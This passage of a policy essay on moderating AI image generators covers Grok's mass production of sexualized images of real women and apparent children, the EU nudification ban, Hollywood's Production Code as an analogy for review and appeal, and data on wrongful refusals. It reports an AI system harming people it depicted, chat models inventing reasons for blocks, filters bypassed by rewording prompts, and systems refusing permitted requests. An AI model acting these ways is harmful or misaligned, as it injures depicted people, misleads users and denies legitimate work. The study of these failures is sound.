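Mann's children couldn't give an adult's consent to the pictures, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a mother may consent for them. But the police had taken lawful work off a museum's walls for weeks, and a fixed rule against images of naked children would have kept it off permanently.

This objection is much weaker for a generator. Mann's photographs are valuable partly because they record a real family, as the napalm photograph recorded a real attack, but a generated picture of an invented child doesn't record anything real. The company would mostly lose illustrations. Maurice Sendak's picture book *In the Night Kitchen* has a naked toddler as its hero, and some librarians painted nappies on him. If a parent asks the generator for a similar bedtime story, it will show the child in pyjamas.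 The case for medical images is stronger, because a nurse may need a diagram of a hernia in an infant, so the company makes one exception for diagrams of part of a body.

### Consent doesn't show in a picture

A rule for images of real people has to depend on whether the person is identifiable and where the picture came from. It can't depend on what the picture looks like, because a nude photograph that a woman posed for can look exactly like one that somebody faked to humiliate her.

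Meta's Oversight Board ruled in July 2024 on explicit AI images of two women in public life. One image, on Instagram, resembled an Indian public figure. A user reported it, but Meta's system automatically closed the report after 48 hours without a review, and did the same with the appeal. Meta removed the picture only after the Board took up the case. The other image, on Facebook, resembled an American public figure, and Meta's software removed it automatically because the company had already added it to a bank of banned pictures. Meta said it relied on news coverage to decide what went into the bank, which does little to protect women whom journalists don't write about.

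Both pictures broke a rule against "derogatory sexualized photoshop". The Board thought users wouldn't understand that phrase and recommended replacing "derogatory" with "non-consensual". It also recommended that Meta treat AI generation or manipulation of a sexual image as a sign that the person shown didn't consent. This is a sensible presumption, since people who want to publish nude pictures of themselves seldom need AI to make them. The Board rejected labels as a remedy because the woman is harmed when people share and view the picture, even if they know it is fake.

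The U.S. Congress took a narrower approach in the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-made ones that a reasonable person couldn't distinguish from real pictures. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

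The Act punishes publishing a picture but not making one, so it may not cover a generator that shows a fake nude to one user. Removing a published picture helps the victim, but only after somebody has seen it. The Act's definition of an intimate image also requires bare genitals or nipples or sexual conduct, so it excludes an edit that puts a colleague in underwear.

### What Grok allowed

On 29 December 2025 the social network X gave its users an easy way to edit pictures with Grok, the chatbot made by its parent company, xAI. Anyone could reply to a photograph and ask Grok's account to change it, and the account would post the result publicly. Users asked it to undress women and children, put them in bikinis and give them sexual poses. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shared a picture of himself in a bikini made with Grok.

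Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. They used two AI models to sort 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualized images of women. By comparison, one of the largest forums for faked sexual videos of real people hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

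The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British campaign group, made a broader and less certain estimate from a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced over eleven days. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sampled images (65 per cent) as sexualized, which scales up to about 3 million. It classed 101 as sexualized images of people who were likely children, which scales up to 23,338.

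Because the estimate is based on 101 pictures, sampling error alone means the total could be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000, even if every age in the analysis was right. The group also used a broad definition of "sexualized", which included people in underwear or swimwear. It didn't look at the original photographs or the prompts, or try to establish consent, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes. Some of the 3 million images may therefore show invented people, or users who wanted to see themselves in a swimsuit.

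Grok's failure was enormous even by the most cautious of these estimates, but they measure different things. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, describes the 23,000 images in CCDH's estimate as child sexual abuse material, a legal category that CCDH didn't count. Some of the images probably belong in it, but nobody has published how many. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 2 per cent of more than 20,000 Grok images showed people who looked 18 or younger, a group that includes some adults.

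### X's changes

On 8 or 9 January, X first limited the feature to paying users. This reduced the number of images, but a subscription doesn't show that the woman in the photograph agreed. On 14 January, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for subscribers. The next day, 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still publicly available, according to Holyrood.

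The new rule had three gaps. First, it named a kind of clothing, and Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. A rule that compared the generated image with the uploaded one would have caught these too. Second, IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reported that X limited its promise to places where undressing real people is illegal, although a woman can suffer the same injury wherever the user is. Third, the restriction didn't apply to Grok's separate app and website, which kept producing sexual content in private.

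Grok's images also show a gap in the invented company's rule. Some of the women appeared drenched in fluids or holding sex toys. A user could make such a picture without removing any clothing, so the company's generator would have allowed it.

### The investigations and lawsuits

None of the main official investigations had reached a decision by early December 2026. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened one into X on 12 January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, says the case now focuses on X's duties to protect people from illegal content. Ofcom had discovered that accounts without verified ages could still see some pornography behind X's age gates. X fixed this, and Ofcom set that part of the case aside without making findings. It had not yet issued a provisional notice against X. If it finds a breach, it can fine X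 up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Ofcom couldn't investigate the separate Grok service for producing illegal images because Britain's Online Safety Act didn't cover that form of generation, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. The Act was written for platforms where users encounter other people's posts, so it doesn't fit well with a chatbot that makes a picture for one person.

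The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that X never mentions Grok in its three annual risk reports, and that in one of them it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as "low risk". She argues that the law already required X to assess Grok, because it is either part of X or a related system.

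Plaintiffs accuse xAI of training Grok on child sexual abuse material and of failing to install what one complaint calls "industry-standard guardrails". No court has yet ruled on these allegations. French prosecutors are also investigating, and suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value.

### The EU's ban on nudification tools

The European Union meanwhile wrote a new prohibition into its AI Act. It took effect on 2 December 2026, and companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The text is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It bans selling, launching or using an AI system that makes or alters either of these:

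- realistic images, video or audio of "an identifiable natural person's intimate parts", or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent";
- child sexual abuse material, with no exception for consent.

A company breaks the ban if its system is intended to make the forbidden pictures. It also breaks the ban if such pictures are a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent them and to correct reported misuse. A single forbidden picture that gets past the safeguards is therefore not automatically a breach. A user breaks the ban only by trying to make the forbidden material, so an accidental nude doesn't count.

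In the regulation's introductory notes, called recitals, the legislators explain what they meant. Intimate parts include the genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. The ban does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, or realistic pictures of partly naked people whose intimate parts are hidden. It allows changing the background of an existing nude, because that exposes nothing more. The clause on child material allows police work and testing whether a system obeys the ban.

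The company tries the ban on some uploaded photographs:

| Request | EU ban | Company's current rule |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague, edited to appear naked | Forbidden | Refuse |
| A colleague, edited to appear in underwear | Allowed if intimate parts stay hidden | Refuse |
| A dressed colleague, edited to hold a sex toy | Probably allowed | Allow |
| A woman's own photograph, to preview breast reconstruction | Allowed with her explicit consent | Refuse |
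| A man's own holiday photograph, without his coat | Allowed | Refuse |

The ban covers the most serious edit but permits the underwear picture that the company has been trying to prevent since its first draft, and it would have permitted many of the bikini images that Grok made. Legislators had a reason to keep it narrow. A law with fines of €35 million needs a narrow definition, and the recitals mention clothing try-on services that the ban should not cover. A company can set a wider rule because its refusal only withholds a picture.

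The ban allows more medical pictures than the company does. It permits the reconstruction patient's picture if she consents. Under the ban, systems intended for intimate images should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent, which supports the company's idea of verified accounts for clinics.

Enforcement has started slowly. Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU after its ban on them began (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*, 2026). In the week before the ban, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework to enforce it (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026). The Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms (Benton, *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake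 apps takes effect*, 2026).

### The company's fixed prohibitions

The existing purpose line protects real people, which doesn't explain a ban on sexual pictures of invented children. The company adds another reason:

*Purpose, added: to prevent sexual images of children, because people can base them on real children or use them to groom and threaten children, and because fakes take up time that investigators need to find real victims.*

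It then writes the rules for children:

- *The generator does not produce a sexual image of anyone who is, or looks, under 18, in any style. No stated age, purpose or setting changes this.*
- *It does not show anyone who is, or looks, under 18 naked or in underwear. The only exception is a medical diagram of part of a body, without a face and never in a photographic style.*
- *If the stated age and the apparent age differ, the younger one counts.*
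- *Invented adults who are naked or in underwear must look at least 25.*

The word "sexual" in the first clause is a standard, and the company usually tries to avoid standards. It keeps this one because a list of poses and props would miss new ones that users came up with. Reviewers refuse when in doubt. The second clause covers most of the difficult cases anyway, and a reviewer can check it by looking at what the child is wearing.

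The rules for real people now read:

- *The generator does not edit a picture of a real person so that the person appears to be wearing less, or so that the picture becomes sexual.*
- *It does not produce a naked, underwear or sexual image of a real person who is alive or died less than 50 years ago, even if the user gives only a name.*
- *It treats every uploaded photograph of a person as a picture of someone who has not consented.*
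- *These rules apply in every app, website and country, and to every user.*

The second clause stops a user who can't upload a photograph of a singer from typing her name instead. The 50-year limit lets an art student generate a picture of Canova's nude statue of Napoleon. Unlike the EU's ban, the clause also covers cartoons, because the Oversight Board was right that a picture can humiliate someone even if nobody believes it is real.

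This rules out some political satire. In 2016 an art collective put up statues of a naked Donald Trump in several American cities, and the generator will not draw anything similar. The company considered an exception for politicians, but it would give a woman running for a town council less protection than her neighbours, and people who fake nudes of female politicians usually call it a joke. Satirists can still use the generator to depict a mayor as a pig, as long as the image isn't sexual.

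The third clause also has a commercial cost. An online shop that wants to let customers see themselves in its swimwear could legally do so in the EU, but it will have to use another company's generator.

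## Organising review, notice and appeal

The hypothetical company has written its prohibitions but hasn't decided who checks a picture, what to tell a user whose request is refused, or who can overrule a refusal. In 1934, Hollywood's studios changed how they handled these three things but left the text of the Production Code almost unchanged, and the Code then had much more effect on films.

### The office that could only persuade

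In 1930 the studios adopted a separate resolution on how to apply the Code. Maltby explains that Will Hays, the trade association's president, wanted responsibility to stay with the studios. The resolution therefore didn't require them to submit scripts, and it left each company to make any changes to its own finished films. If a studio and the review office disagreed, a "jury" of the member companies' heads of production decided whether the film obeyed the Code. Each juror would eventually have a film of his own in dispute, so he had a good reason to be lenient.

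Jason Joy's office couldn't order cuts, so his best argument was that studios would save money by not shooting scenes that state censors would remove. Paramount listened, but by October 1930 Fox was ignoring his suggestions on one film, and Warner Bros. was sending him neither scripts nor finished prints. Studios tended to cooperate more if they depended on neighbourhood and small-town cinemas.

Persuasion had some effect, since censors' cuts fell by 30 to 50 per cent in about the first two years of the Code. The association also gradually strengthened the office. In September 1931 it made script submission compulsory and let the office appeal jury decisions to the association's board of directors. In 1933 a studio official noticed that the wording of the office's letters had changed from "it is recommended" to "it is inadmissible". In April 1934 a jury even rejected MGM's new Tarzan film.

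Maltby treats the reform of July 1934 as the end of a long negotiation. He argues that the industry later exaggerated how much had changed in order to look repentant. Public opinion had also become more conservative, so the better procedure doesn't fully explain the cleaner films.

### The seal and the cinemas

In the spring of 1934 American bishops organised the Legion of Decency, whose members pledged to stay away from immoral films. Its only large boycott was in Philadelphia, where Warner Bros., the last studio holding out, owned many cinemas. Takings there reportedly fell by 40 per cent.

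On 13 June the association's board abolished the producers' jury and turned the office into the PCA, with more staff and Joseph Breen in charge. Member companies agreed not to release or distribute any film without a PCA seal.

The board also agreed to a fine of $25,000 for violations, but it never collected one, and trying to would probably have broken antitrust law. The studios' control of distribution was a much stronger sanction. About 70 per cent of film revenue came from the first-run cinemas of the largest companies, and a producer without a seal couldn't distribute a film through those companies.

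In a foreword dated December 1944, the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America still called the system "purely voluntary", but added that all the major companies and 99 per cent of the others used it. A studio could ignore the Production Code Administration (PCA), but it would lose most of its audience.

### From script to seal

The association's amended resolution set out this procedure:

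1. The studio sends the PCA a script in confidence.
2. The PCA replies with confidential advice on where the script breaks the Code, and where other people are likely to object even if it doesn't.
3. The studio revises the script and shoots the film.
4. The studio submits the finished film before the negative goes to the laboratory for printing.
5. The PCA states in writing whether the film conforms and, if not, "specifically wherein either by theme, treatment or incident" it breaks the Code.
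6. The studio makes the changes or appeals to the association's board of directors, whose decision is final.

The PCA had 72 hours to comment on a script. Its comments were only advice, however forcefully Breen put them, because the PCA's only real power was to refuse the finished film a seal. Studios still had good reason to take the advice, since changing a page of script cost much less than reshooting a scene.

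The review of *His Girl Friday*, a comedy about newspaper reporters, is an example of this process going smoothly. On 24 August 1939 Breen wrote to Harry Cohn, the head of Columbia Pictures, that the draft script was mostly acceptable. His own objections were only to the word "lousy" and to any suggestion that one character was a prostitute.

In his other objections, he predicted what censors would cut or reject. He said the British censors would not accept an insane character, and that censors might remove talk of "doing away with the profit system". Because states and countries without the death penalty usually cut gallows scenes, he advised the studio to shoot an alternative. In a separate letter he warned that the script could offend journalists, a concern unrelated to the Code.

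Five days later Breen met the producer and the director, Howard Hawks. They agreed to make the condemned man "a confused soul" instead of insane, and to cut the drunken newspapermen from the story. Breen had separated what the Code forbade from what others might dislike, so the studio knew which points it could argue about.

Other negotiations were less candid. Writers often left in material they expected to lose so that they could trade it for something else. When Breen called the story of *Each Dawn I Die* "thoroughly and completely unacceptable", he was opening a negotiation. Shots the PCA had objected to often remained in the finished film.

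The PCA could also delay a film for reasons unrelated to its content. Breen rejected Mae West's *It Ain't No Sin* on 2 June 1934, and within four days Paramount had re-edited it so heavily that he was willing to pass it. But Martin Quigley, Breen's Catholic ally, didn't want a West film with that title to appear just as the association was announcing its reforms. New York's censors then rejected the film. It received its seal in mid-August and became *Belle of the Nineties*. Paramount made much smaller changes after New York's rejection than it had already accepted.

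Appeals remained within the industry after 1934. *Investigation of concentration of economic power* (1940), a US government study, noted that only the member companies' presidents could review Breen's findings. The presidents were further from the sets than the old jury and worried more about politicians and bankers, so they had less reason to indulge a producer.

The association's directors seldom overruled Breen. In a letter printed in Harrison's Reports (1946), a trade paper, the association insisted that they had done so "on several occasions", and gave the example of *The Outlaw*, which the PCA rejected in 1941. That was a tiny share of the more than 6,000 feature films the office had dealt with by late 1944. Studios probably found it easier to bargain with Breen than to appeal against his decisions.

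### The safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland*

A Baltimore exhibitor named Freedman showed the film *Revenge at Daybreak* without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state admitted that the board would have licensed the film, but convicted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction because of the board's procedures, without deciding whether its standards were too vague.

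The board had no deadline. If it rejected a film, the exhibitor had to go to court, prove that the law protected the film, and keep it off the screen in the meantime. In the only reported case that showed how long this took, the first ruling took four months and finally clearing the film took six.

The Court didn't forbid Maryland to review films in advance, but it required three safeguards:

- The censor has to prove that the Constitution doesn't protect the film.
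- Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either license the film or go to court to stop it. Any restraint before the court's decision must be as brief as possible.
- The procedure must assure a prompt final decision by a judge.

Justice Brennan, who wrote the opinion, argued that a censor may care less about free expression than a court does "because the censor's business is to censor". He noted that Maryland's highest court had reversed the board in every reported case. He cited only three, and exhibitors presumably appealed when they had a strong case, so the board's ordinary decisions may have been better than that record suggests.

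Brennan's point about money is harder to answer. A cinema owner may earn too little from one film to pay for a long lawsuit, and a distributor can show it in another state instead. A mistaken rejection then becomes final because nobody finds it worth challenging. Brennan thought a faster procedure was possible. A New York law on obscene books required a judge to hold a hearing one day after the parties had set out their dispute and to decide within two days of the hearing's end.

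Justices Douglas and Black agreed with the result but would have abolished all film censorship, "no matter how speedy or prolonged it may be". Maryland instead revised its law and kept its board, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *Freedman v. Maryland*.

### Whether a blocked image resembles prior restraint

Lawyers use "prior restraint" for an official order that stops expression before it reaches an audience, so a private company's block doesn't count as one. People can still disagree about whether the two are similar enough to need similar safeguards.

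The resemblance is close in some ways. The system decides before anyone has seen the picture, and the user has to challenge the decision. Brennan's remark about censors also fits the company's safety staff quite well, because a scandalous picture can bring headlines and lawsuits, while a user whose harmless request is refused usually gives up. That user has much less at stake than a cinema owner, and almost nobody will write to complain about a refused birthday card.

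On the other hand, a company that declines to make a picture hasn't forbidden anyone else to make it. The user can draw it, hire an artist or try another generator, and nobody will prosecute them. In some respects the company is closer to a portrait painter who turns down a commission than to Maryland's board of censors. The user can also reword the request and get an answer in seconds, which no exhibitor could do.

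The argument from alternatives holds as long as users have real alternatives. It weakens if the few largest companies adopt the same rules, as the film studios did, or if the generator is part of software that a school or employer requires. It is also weaker when the company suspends an account, because the user loses much more than one picture.

The comparison supports giving users a reason and a second opinion, because a company's reviewers are open to the same bias that worried Brennan. It doesn't show that a company has to make every lawful image. The burden of proof applies less directly. The company should have to justify refusing a picture that might only offend the person who asked for it, but it has good reason to refuse while in doubt if the picture might injure a colleague or a child.

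### Checking video while the user watches

Most generators check the request and then the finished image, much as the PCA read a script and later watched the film. Live video doesn't fit this order because the user watches it while the model is still producing it. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) describes how the video company Runway planned to deal with this.

The system checks the user's text and any uploaded picture, and starts the video if they pass. As the video streams, the system sends frames to a classifier and stops the stream if the classifier finds something forbidden. It then checks the whole clip before the user can download or share it, because a clip can be harmful even if each frame looks harmless.

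The classifier, made by a company called Zentropi, has about 25 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion for each decision, so a review takes less than half a second on average. In Runway's tests, the check on the request stopped most of the worst material. Borderline requests sometimes got through and produced glimpses of forbidden content, such as a woman's nipples, before the stream stopped.

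Half a second is about twelve frames of film, and it is only the average, so some cases take longer. That delay is a tolerable failure for a rule against unwanted nudity, but it is much worse for a rule that protects real people, because a user who is recording the screen needs only one frame. The invented company would therefore not accept photographs of people in a live mode.

The final check can withhold a clip whose frames all passed, but it can't restore a video that the system stopped partway, because there is no complete clip to judge in context. A director whose battle scene stops at the first arrow wound has no finished scene to show a reviewer. McDowell gives no figures for how often the system stops a permitted video, though this matters a great deal to paying users.

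### Changing the picture instead of refusing it

The PCA rarely rejected a story outright and preferred to change films, sometimes only slightly. Warner Bros., for example, altered one word of the final song in *Gold Diggers of 1937* so that local censors wouldn't cut up the whole number.

Software can now do something similar. In *SafeEditor*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model that takes a finished picture and the user's prompt, outputs a written judgement of whether the picture is acceptable, and redraws it if it isn't, repeating this until the picture passes. To create training examples, they used GPT-4o to judge 27,253 generated pictures and rewrite the prompts of those that needed changing. An image model then drew the new versions, in up to four rounds.

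One test compared SafeEditor with four filters that only block, using prompts that sound harmful but aren't, together with some unsafe ones. The filters' wrongful-block rates ranged from 0.83 to 31.42 per cent, while SafeEditor's was 0.13 per cent.

The comparison somewhat favours SafeEditor. Zhang and colleagues counted a picture as blocked only if SafeEditor still hadn't accepted it after three edits. If it added a coat to a harmless statue and then accepted the result, that didn't count as an error, even though the user had asked for the statue without one. GPT-4o, whose judgements SafeEditor had learned from, also decided which pictures were really safe.

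Another test compared SafeEditor with two methods that change the prompt, or the image model's internal version of it, before the model draws anything. All the prompts came from collections designed to produce unsafe pictures. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches the user's original words, and a higher score means a closer match.

| Method | Pictures judged safe | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
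| No safeguard | 85.26% | 33.57 |
| PromptGuard, which changes the prompt | 96.92% | 25.06 |
| SAFREE, which changes the prompt | 93.84% | 32.34 |
| SafeEditor, which changes the picture | 94.35% | 32.55 |

PromptGuard was the safest, but its pictures often didn't match what the user had asked for. SafeEditor's pictures were much closer to the request, but SAFREE's were almost as close, so editing the picture has only a small advantage over careful changes to the prompt. About one picture in eighteen was still unsafe after SafeEditor's edits, so a company would need a final check that can block pictures.

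The main objection to altering pictures is that the user may not know it has happened. When RKO was filming *Winterset* in 1936, Breen suggested replacing the word "capitalist" with "lunatic" or something else to reduce what he saw as radical propaganda. The studio knew about the proposal and could argue, but cinema audiences had no way to tell which lines the PCA had influenced.

Like the audience of a censored film, a user whose request the software quietly rewrites may not know that anything was changed. If a history teacher asks for a picture of a field hospital in 1916 and gets one with clean bandages and cheerful patients, she may think the model is bad at history or, worse, that hospitals looked like that. She can't appeal against a change she hasn't noticed. A silently altered medical diagram could be dangerous.

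Still, a notice for every adjustment would be tiresome, and some users will be glad to get a picture they can use. SafeEditor generates written reasoning before each edit, so a product built on it could answer much of the objection by showing users a short version.

The generator should also refuse some requests outright rather than alter them, even with a notice. If a user asks to see a colleague naked, showing her in a swimsuit instead would still humiliate her.

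### Refusals without reasons

In late 2024, Gao and colleagues collected the policies of 14 AI tools and found moderation rules on 44 web pages, mixed in with terms of service, help articles and FAQs. All the tools were American, and some may have changed their policies since.

Only five of the 14 tools clearly explained how to appeal without going to court. Most of those appeals covered only suspended accounts, so users could not use them to challenge a blocked prompt or picture. Only three tools invited feedback from users who thought a block was mistaken. DreamStudio, an image generator that blurred pictures it considered inappropriate, told unhappy users that they could always try another prompt.

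To learn how users experienced this, the researchers took a random sample of 130 Reddit posts, with 3,839 comments, about six of the tools. Users often received only a general notice that they had broken a policy. When they asked the chatbot for details, it might invent some. One user generating pencil sketches of foxes had one of four pictures blocked, and ChatGPT said it didn't know why. The chat model often has no access to the reason, because a separate classifier made the decision.

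Some users worried about hidden penalties. One complained that every failed prompt counted towards an undisclosed limit, after which the company would ban the account. Another stopped using the tool after receiving so many warnings "for nothing". A user OpenAI had banned over image requests said it took five months to get the account back. A Midjourney user who tried to appeal was told that the "AI moderator" had flagged the prompt as probably breaking the rules, which repeated the original refusal.

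In 1934, the PCA had to put its objections in writing and identify the offending theme or incident. The users who complained had received far less explanation.

Companies have a reason to explain less than Breen did, because a detailed explanation helps people evade the rule. Studios learned from the PCA's letters how to stay barely inside the Code. But a company can tell a user which clause it applied without revealing which word or score triggered the refusal. For example, telling a user that the generator won't make a nude image of a colleague doesn't help them get around the rule.

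### A minimum procedure for the nudity rule

Supporters of appeals tend to overlook that dishonest users can appeal too. Suppose the first check catches 95 per cent of forbidden pictures, and a second model, which reviews appeals and makes independent errors, would catch 90 per cent. If every refused user appeals, the share of forbidden pictures that get through rises from 5 per cent to 14.5 per cent. That may be acceptable when the forbidden picture is a nude of an invented adult, but it would be reckless when the picture shows a child.

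Human reviewers are too expensive to handle every appeal. If the company blocks 200,000 pictures a day, people appeal against 1 per cent of those decisions, and each appeal takes three minutes to review, the work takes 100 hours a day, or about 14 full-time staff. If people appeal against 10 per cent, the company needs more than 140. It therefore uses a second model for the less serious appeals and human reviewers for the rest.

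The company adds these clauses:

- *When the generator refuses or alters a picture, it immediately tells the user which clause it applied, and whether the problem was the request, an uploaded picture or the result.*
- *The reason comes from the check that made the decision. The chat model does not guess.*
- *The generator alters a picture only to cover nudity in an everyday scene, and tells the user that it has done so.*
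- *A user can ask for a second look with one click. A different model then examines the request, the conversation and the picture together, and answers within a minute. If it also refuses, the user can ask a person to decide within two working days.*
- *Under the clauses that protect children and real people, the appeal goes straight to a trained person.*
- *In a doubtful case, the reviewer refuses under those clauses and allows the picture under the others.*
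- *Refusals that a reviewer has reversed do not count against an account. A person decides every permanent suspension, and a different person hears any appeal against it.*

The company can still freeze an account while someone investigates, for example if the user appears to be making sexual images of children. The last clause gives that user a way to get the decision corrected if the suspicion is wrong.

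Staff try the procedure on some of their usual requests:

| Request | Result | Notice to the user | What an appeal does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mother breastfeeding in a café | The generator covers the nipple | "Everyday scenes cover nudity by default. Adults can change this in settings." | The setting makes an appeal unnecessary |
| A breast self-examination diagram, which the output check mistakes for a nude | Wrongful block | "The finished picture seems to show nudity that you didn't ask for." | The second model reads the request and releases the diagram |
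| A lingerie portrait, requested by an adult whom the software takes for a teenager | Refusal | "Your account is in the teen tier." | The user can confirm her age |
| A colleague's photograph, edited to show her in underwear | Refusal | "We don't edit photographs so that someone appears to be wearing less." | A person confirms the refusal |

The one-minute answer will probably help more people than the human review. For example, if a nursing lecturer needs the diagram for a class this afternoon, a correct decision on Thursday will come too late.

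The patient who wants to preview her breast reconstruction can also appeal, but she will lose because the software applied the rule correctly and reviewers cannot make exceptions. Her notice should include this at the start, so that she doesn't wait two days for a person to repeat the answer.

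## Measuring wrongful blocks, misses and uneven enforcement

Appeals will show the invented company some of its errors, but they are a poor sample, because nobody appeals when the generator gives them a forbidden picture they wanted. To find out whether its nudity rule works, the company has to look for both wrongful blocks and misses itself.

### One day's errors

Suppose the generator receives 10 million requests a day and the rule forbids 0.5 per cent of them, or 50,000. The classifiers catch 95 per cent of those, but they also block 2 per cent of the 9.95 million permitted requests. The first row of this table gives the result, and the other two rows change the assumptions:

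| Permitted requests blocked | Forbidden requests caught | Misses | Wrongful blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 2,500 | 199,000 | 19% |
| 0.2% | 95% | 2,500 | 19,900 | 70% |
| 0.2% | 80% | 10,000 | 19,900 | 67% |

In the first row, the classifier catches 95 per cent of forbidden requests but also blocks 2 per cent of permitted ones. Permitted requests outnumber forbidden ones by 199 to 1, so that 2 per cent is about four times the number of all forbidden requests, and about four out of five blocks are wrong.

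Achieving the second row's results requires a better classifier. If the company keeps the old one and only demands stronger evidence before blocking, it will also catch fewer forbidden requests, as in the third row. Compared with the first row, the third has 7,500 more misses and 179,100 fewer wrongful blocks, or about 24 fewer for each extra miss. The change is worthwhile if a miss is less than 24 times as bad as a wrongful block. An unrequested nude on a party invitation probably meets that condition, but a faked nude of a colleague doesn't, so the clauses need separate thresholds and separate figures.

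Wrongful blocks are easy to count. If staff check 1,000 of the blocks in the first row, they will find about 800 mistakes. Misses are much rarer, at roughly one in 3,900 of the 9.75 million requests that went through, so staff who checked 10,000 finished pictures would find only two or three. The company therefore has staff check mainly pictures that the classifier almost blocked, plus a smaller random sample of the rest, and weights the results to match the day's traffic. The company still learns little about forbidden pictures that the classifier passed with high confidence.

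### Tests of refusals since 2024

In the 2024 audit that included the breastfeeding baby and the museum sculpture, Riccio and colleagues made 805 attempts, of which the services blocked 24.17 per cent. Two models blocked pictures of "a person with severe acne", and two blocked pictures of "an obese person", because their checks classed the finished pictures as unsafe. Microsoft's Image Creator, which ran on OpenAI's DALL-E 3, interfered in some way with 83 per cent of the prompts about artistic nudity.

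The researchers chose subjects that carry a social stigma, so we can infer little about ordinary requests from the 24 per cent figure. Some of the refusals were correct under the written rules, since OpenAI and Midjourney then banned even non-explicit nudity. But several models would draw an undressed Venus if the prompt named Botticelli's painting and left out the word "nude", so the filters for that word were stricter than the checks on finished pictures.

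Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) built *OVERT*, a larger test for wrongful refusals. They used a language model to turn harmless questions that sound dangerous into image requests, such as one for a tutorial on destroying buildings with fireworks in the game Minecraft. They removed any harmful requests and kept the 4,600 that another model tended to refuse. They also had the language model rewrite some of these into harmful versions. The table gives results for a sample of the harmless requests and for the harmful versions. A system handled a harmful request safely if it refused or produced a harmless picture.

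| System | Permitted requests refused | Permitted requests about sexual content refused | Harmful requests handled safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 7.5% | 19.5% |
| DALL-E 3, through its developer interface | 18.5% | 34.0% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 68.0% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 35.9% | 62.0% | 62.2% |
| DALL-E 3, in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 36.5% | 82.5% |

Systems that handled harmful requests well tended to refuse more permitted ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898. But the trade-off isn't fixed, since DALL-E 3's developer version handled harmful requests better than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1-Pro and refused fewer permitted ones. DALL-E 3 gave very different results in its developer version and in ChatGPT, and Cheng and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT applied stricter filters.

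In the illegal activities category, DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT refused more of the permitted requests (74 per cent) than of the harmful ones (67 per cent). It refused a permitted prompt about a video game in which the player plans heroin-smuggling routes, but did not refuse the harmful counterpart, a realistic scene of smugglers planning routes in a warehouse. The percentages are much higher than users would see in practice, because the researchers picked prompts that a model was likely to refuse. People who checked a sample also found that a few of the supposedly permitted prompts were harmful.

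The 2026 results vary even more between products. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied stereotypes by requesting neutral scenes, such as a person sprinting on a track. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2 per cent of these requests, compared with 0.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT Image 2. Most of Nano Banana 2's failures were on requests about race, religion or profession. The scenes came from lists of recorded stereotypes, which may have set off Google's filters, and some of the failures could have been technical.

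Misses are now the larger problem for some kinds of harm. *FVH-Bench* (2026) tested eleven generators with requests for pictures that aren't openly shocking but would help somebody do harm. The generators refused 2.45 per cent of these requests on average, and GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 5.38 per cent. These tests used different prompts from the 2024 audit, so they can't establish a trend. But they show that at least one leading generator can now draw almost any ordinary scene without a refusal, and that checks designed to spot nudity and gore don't help much when the danger comes from the picture's intended use.

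### The figures that companies publish

The choice of test prompts can greatly change a company's results. OpenAI's GPT-4o image generator wrongly refused 14.4 per cent of permitted requests in conversations drawn from testers' attacks, but 0.7 per cent on prompts meant to reflect real use. Even at the lower rate, the invented company would wrongly block about 70,000 requests a day. Forbidden output was more common on the realistic prompts, at 6.8 per cent against 2.9 per cent on the attack conversations, and OpenAI didn't explain why.

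OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports both errors for each subject, which makes it a good model for other companies. Here are four of its six subjects, with the results converted into error rates:

| Subject | Forbidden videos missed | Permitted videos blocked |
|---|---|---|
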